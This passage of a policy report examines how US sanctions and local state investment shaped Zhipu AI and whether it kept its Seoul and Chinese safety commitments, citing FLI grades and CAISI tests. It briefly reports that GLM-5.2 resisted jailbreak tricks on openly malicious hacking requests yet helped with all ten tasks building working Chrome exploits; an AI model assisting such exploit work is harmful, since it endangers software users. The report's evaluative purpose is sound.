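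Private investors also kept investing in Zhipu. Lenovo's venture arm agreed to invest 100 million yuan on 7 February 2025, three weeks after the US added Zhipu to the Entity List, and new investors were still paying the same share price as in December. If Zhipu had lost its other sources of money, it would probably have had to sell its shares for less.

A second possible cause is the US outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025 and limits American investment in Chinese companies working on AI and some other technologies. In December 2025 Knowledge Atlas Technology cited this rule when it barred sales of its shares to US persons in the Hong Kong listing. The rule alone would have let Americans invest in Zhipu if they notified the US government, but because Zhipu was also on the Entity List, they could not buy its shares until they were publicly traded, with a few exceptions.

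The timing does not rule this explanation out. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023 and the Treasury published the final rule in October 2024, so American investors could have withdrawn before the December round. But there was little American money to lose. The only buyer with an obvious foreign owner in the 2024 rounds above was the Saudi fund Prosperity7, which invested 213 million yuan. The rule may also have discouraged Americans from investing through Chinese venture funds, which would not show in the buyers' names.

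The third possible explanation is the rush among cities to attract AI companies after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four days after the US rule took effect, so the timing hardly separates the effects of the two events. Zhuhai's investment provides the best evidence. Huafa signed an agreement for its first 100 million yuan on 26 January, six days after R1's release and ten days after the listing. State-owned groups rarely decide on such a sum that fast, so the talks had probably begun before either event. Huafa signed for another 400 million yuan on 17 March, when cities were competing openly for AI companies. DeepSeek's success may well explain this increase, though the first agreement could also have been an instalment of a larger plan.

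Chengdu also seems to have been interested in Zhipu before the city announced its investment, since Zhipu had registered its subsidiary there almost three months earlier, on 27 December 2024.

Most likely, Zhipu was already raising money from local governments in late 2024, and DeepSeek's success made more cities eager to invest and to publicise their investments. The US measures probably made foreign money harder to get, but they did not start Zhipu's turn to state funding. A comparison with similar Chinese AI companies that were not on the Entity List would test this better. If cities invested just as heavily in those companies in early 2025, the listing had little effect.

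The Entity List decision did not leave Zhipu dependent on state money for long. Its Hong Kong share sale in July 2026 raised almost ten times what the eight local state funds had paid for all their shares.

The state money may also have helped cause the listing, since the large December investments came just before it. The committee has never said whether it took them into account.

### US action since the listing

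Zhipu is almost certainly still on the Entity List in December 2026. There is no sign that the committee has removed it, and every department would have to agree to its removal.

The US government has also adopted measures that affect many Chinese companies at once. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of companies that it says support China's military. The list now has 188 names, including Zhipu's shareholder Alibaba (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the companies provide safe and reliable services (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). The October order and the November chip rule apply to Chinese AI companies whether or not a city owns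 shares in them, so buying out its state shareholders would not exempt Zhipu from either measure.

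## Whether state shareholders have affected Zhipu's safety commitments

Zhipu's safety commitments are a good place to look for evidence of whether local state funds changed how it develops its models. Zhipu made them publicly in May 2024, with a deadline, before most of the funds bought their shares. It missed the deadline before any city announced a 2025 investment, and Chinese developers with less state money have done no better. The public evidence gives no good reason to blame or credit the funds, though it is too thin to rule out a small effect.

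### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AI policy database AGORA, contains the full text and the first 16 signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16, although the organisers had also approached others. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

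Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. One such risk would be that a model gives an amateur practical help in making a biological weapon. The company must set a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it will stay below that threshold, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

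The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check. Without knowing a company's thresholds, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has held back a dangerous model.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. They apply only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so Zhipu could argue that its own models fall short. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model Zhipu released in June 2026 was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. But the same argument would exempt many of the signatories, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver published frameworks anyway.

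Under the commitments, companies should also define their thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate, and they can share sensitive details with them privately. Zhipu could therefore work closely with the Chinese government on safety without violating the commitments, but it would still have to publish a framework.

When Zhipu signed the safety commitments, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said it was "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Beijing's AI fund may already have been a shareholder by then.

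### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months later, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic safety commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance behind the commitments, and a think tank under the ministry announced them. Singer points out that this backing gives them more weight in China than an ordinary industry pledge.

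The two texts overlap a good deal. Both require companies to test their models for weaknesses by having experts attack them, put someone in charge of safety, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

The Chinese text gives more detail on ordinary security. Companies promise to protect training data from tampering, encrypt users' data, test their infrastructure for vulnerabilities and take suitable precautions with open-source releases. The open-source promise is relevant to Zhipu's downloadable models.

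The Chinese text is much weaker on severe risks. Companies must define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they do not promise to stop if a model crosses one, and they have no deadline for publishing a framework. When they test large models, their priority is reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The commitment on frontier research mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents but does not specify what a company should do about them.

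Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI. If so, national economic policy explains the softer text better than pressure from any company's shareholders. The list of signatories supports this, since the state-owned China Mobile accepted the same terms as Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### What Zhipu has done since

Zhipu had still not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when it was almost 16 months late. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, included none from Zhipu in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, also found no framework, and Zhipu confirmed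 this in its answers to the institute's survey. Neither source covers anything Zhipu may have published after that date.

Zhipu has also published little about severe risks in particular models. Its technical report on GLM-5, released in early 2026, gives no details of any tests for biological or chemical dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. According to CAISI, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, it published no results on the model's hacking abilities, its safeguards, or its resistance to attackers trying to take control of an AI agent. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its flagship model.

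In the same survey, Zhipu said it has a safety team with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. It said it monitors its own staff's use of its models, keeps records of that use for at least 30 days, and has tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it has a plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but has not published it because the field is changing fast and much remains uncertain. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify these answers.

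In one answer, Zhipu said it has a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. This suggests that Zhipu has set such a threshold, which would fulfil part of the Seoul commitments. But it has not published it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is strict or whether any model has come close to it.

When CAISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 after the release, the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used known tricks to get around its restrictions. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, where the testers did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. These results apply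 to the model as Zhipu released it, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove its safeguards.

### Zhipu's safety grades

Zhipu got a D- overall in the summer 2026 index, scoring 0.88 out of 4.3 and ranking fifth of nine companies. Its best grade was a C- for current harms, which depends partly on how its models perform in standard safety tests. It got an F for risk assessment, governance and existential safety (preparing for AI that could match or exceed humans).

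Zhipu has no safety framework, but the reviewers gave it a D- in that category, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. They considered it more open than its Chinese peers but criticised it for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance. The Future of Life Institute found no Zhipu research on preventing extreme risks published by the end of May 2026, compared with four papers from Alibaba and 46 from Anthropic.

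The grade was slightly lower than the D (1.12) Zhipu received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The drop is weak evidence that Zhipu became less safe, because seven of the eight companies graded both times lost points, and the institute had added a reviewer and two measures in between. Zhipu lost 0.24 points, while DeepSeek lost 0.55 and the American company xAI lost 0.52.

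### What regulation can explain

State shareholders could make Zhipu safer by passing on the central government's concerns about AI, or less safe by pressing for growth and local projects. They could also make no difference if regulators already decide how every Chinese developer behaves.

Regulation explains some of Zhipu's behaviour well. The company would need to monitor its models and stay in contact with officials even if no city owned shares in it. Rules from 2023 require any company that offers generative AI to the public in China to remove illegal content, adjust the model that produced it and report the incident to the authorities. A 2025 technical standard sets out how to assess a model's security. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have met their legal duties.

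But these rules mostly concern content, not the catastrophic risks that the Seoul commitments address. As of June 2026, China had no binding national rule on severe risks from frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document, recommends regular tests for loss of control and warns about knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as deception and self-replication but requires tests only for cyberattacks.

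Chinese regulation therefore allows developers to neglect severe risks but does not force them to, and a Chinese company that publishes no framework breaks no law. Companies elsewhere face more pressure. The institute links recent updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But law is only part of the explanation, because the French company Mistral signed the safety commitments in Seoul and has no framework either.

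The Chinese government can also influence companies it does not own. Those that follow its guidance have better access to subsidies, tax breaks and public contracts. The government can also give companies direct instructions. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, although DeepSeek had much less state money than Zhipu.

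By contrast, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No other leader of the nine companies in the index had signed it. Zhang signed after all five of that year's city deals, while local state funds still had their special contractual rights, so the funds either did not object or could not stop him. However, signing the statement required little of Zhipu and does not replace the framework the company promised.

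### Whether the funds pushed for growth or for safety

State owners could plausibly have weakened Zhipu's safety work, because the cities wanted business and Zhipu may have given their local projects staff and money that it could have used for safety. But private investors also want growth. Showing that state ownership made a difference would require evidence that the cities pushed for growth harder than private investors did or opposed particular safety measures, and no such evidence is public.

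Zhipu's recent strategy is some evidence against lasting pressure for quick returns. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that founder Tang Jie told staff in a July 2026 letter that the company would spend two years on frontier research and would not pursue short-term income from AI applications. By then the funds had lost their special rights and Zhipu had raised far more money elsewhere, so the letter provides little evidence about the funds' influence in 2025. The change is also not clearly good for safety, since Zhipu now wants to build more powerful models and still has no public thresholds for them.

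Customers' demands can affect safety too. In September 2026 Zhipu said it would offer businesses a service that stores neither their inputs nor the model's answers, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). This should make the service more attractive to banks and technology companies with confidential data, but it could also make misuse harder to investigate because Zhipu would have no record to examine.

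There is even less evidence that the funds made Zhipu safer. None of the cities announced a safety condition when it invested. The central government can also influence Zhipu through its regulators, without going through Hangzhou or Chengdu. The internal measures Zhipu described in 2026 may be improvements, but no evidence connects them to its shareholders.

### Comparing Zhipu with itself and with other developers

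Zhipu had no safety framework either before or after March 2025, when the cities began to announce their investments. The Paris deadline passed about three weeks before Hangzhou's announcement, so the 2025 deals are unlikely to have caused Zhipu to miss it.

March 2025 does not cleanly separate the periods before and after state investment, however, because funds from Beijing and Tianjin had invested in 2024 and Zhuhai's Huafa Group signed its first agreement two weeks before the Paris summit. The earlier investors could have discouraged Zhipu from publishing a framework, or Zhipu might have published one late even without the cities' investment. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

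Other developers provide a second test. The table combines the lists of signatories with the findings of METR and the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | State money or ties | Signed in Seoul or later | Among first signatories of the Chinese commitments | Published framework | Index score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Local state funds | Yes | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Less than Zhipu | No | Yes | No | 0.47 |
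| MiniMax | Less than Zhipu | Yes | Yes | No | Not graded |
| Moonshot | Less than Zhipu | No | No | None listed | Not graded |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | State-linked | Yes | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | State-linked | Yes | No | No | Not graded |

MiniMax is the most useful comparison because it has less state money than Zhipu but made the same promise and has not kept it either. DeepSeek never promised a framework, so its failure to publish one is weaker evidence. It scored lower than Zhipu on safety, but part of the difference may be because Zhipu answered the institute's survey and DeepSeek did not. Alibaba did not answer it either but scored 0.87, almost the same as Zhipu.

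State ties do not prevent a developer from publishing a safety framework. G42, which has ties to the Emirati government, has published one, though the Technology Innovation Institute, which has ties to the same government, had not by December 2025.

In the small group of 20 companies that METR tracks, a company's country predicts whether it has published a safety framework better than its state ties do. Twelve of the companies have published a framework, six have not, and two, IBM and Samsung, have published something narrower. All three Chinese companies are among the six. If the six were drawn at random from the 20, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Two of the three state-linked companies, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, are also among the six, but a random draw would include at least two of the three about 20% of the time.

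These odds are only a rough guide, since companies do not decide such things at random and Chinese developers share a market and a political system as well as a set of laws. Because no Chinese signatory has published a framework, the comparison also cannot show whether state money makes publication less likely within China. The funds could also have affected things outsiders do not see, such as how long Zhipu tests a model before release. A better test may come after January 2027, when the funds can start selling their shares. If several sell and Zhipu's safety practices stay the same, it will be harder to argue that the funds were keeping Zhipu from doing more on safety.

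### The US listing and foreign safety testers

The Entity List decision, which came less than four weeks before the Paris summit, is another possible but weak explanation for the missing framework. Zhipu did not need American technology to publish a document, and MiniMax missed the same deadline even though the decision did not name it.

The listing could more plausibly hinder joint testing. CAISI and its British counterpart test OpenAI's models before release. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List, so a similar arrangement with Zhipu would be politically awkward. It could also require a licence if American testers sent Zhipu any technology covered by the export rules.

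There is no public evidence that Zhipu's addition to the Entity List has stopped such an arrangement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, but it tested DeepSeek's models the same way, and DeepSeek is not on the list. Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey more than a year after it was added, so it has not cut itself off from foreign safety groups.

Whatever the reason, foreign testers see Zhipu's models late. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, when anyone could have downloaded the model and Zhipu could no longer recall it.
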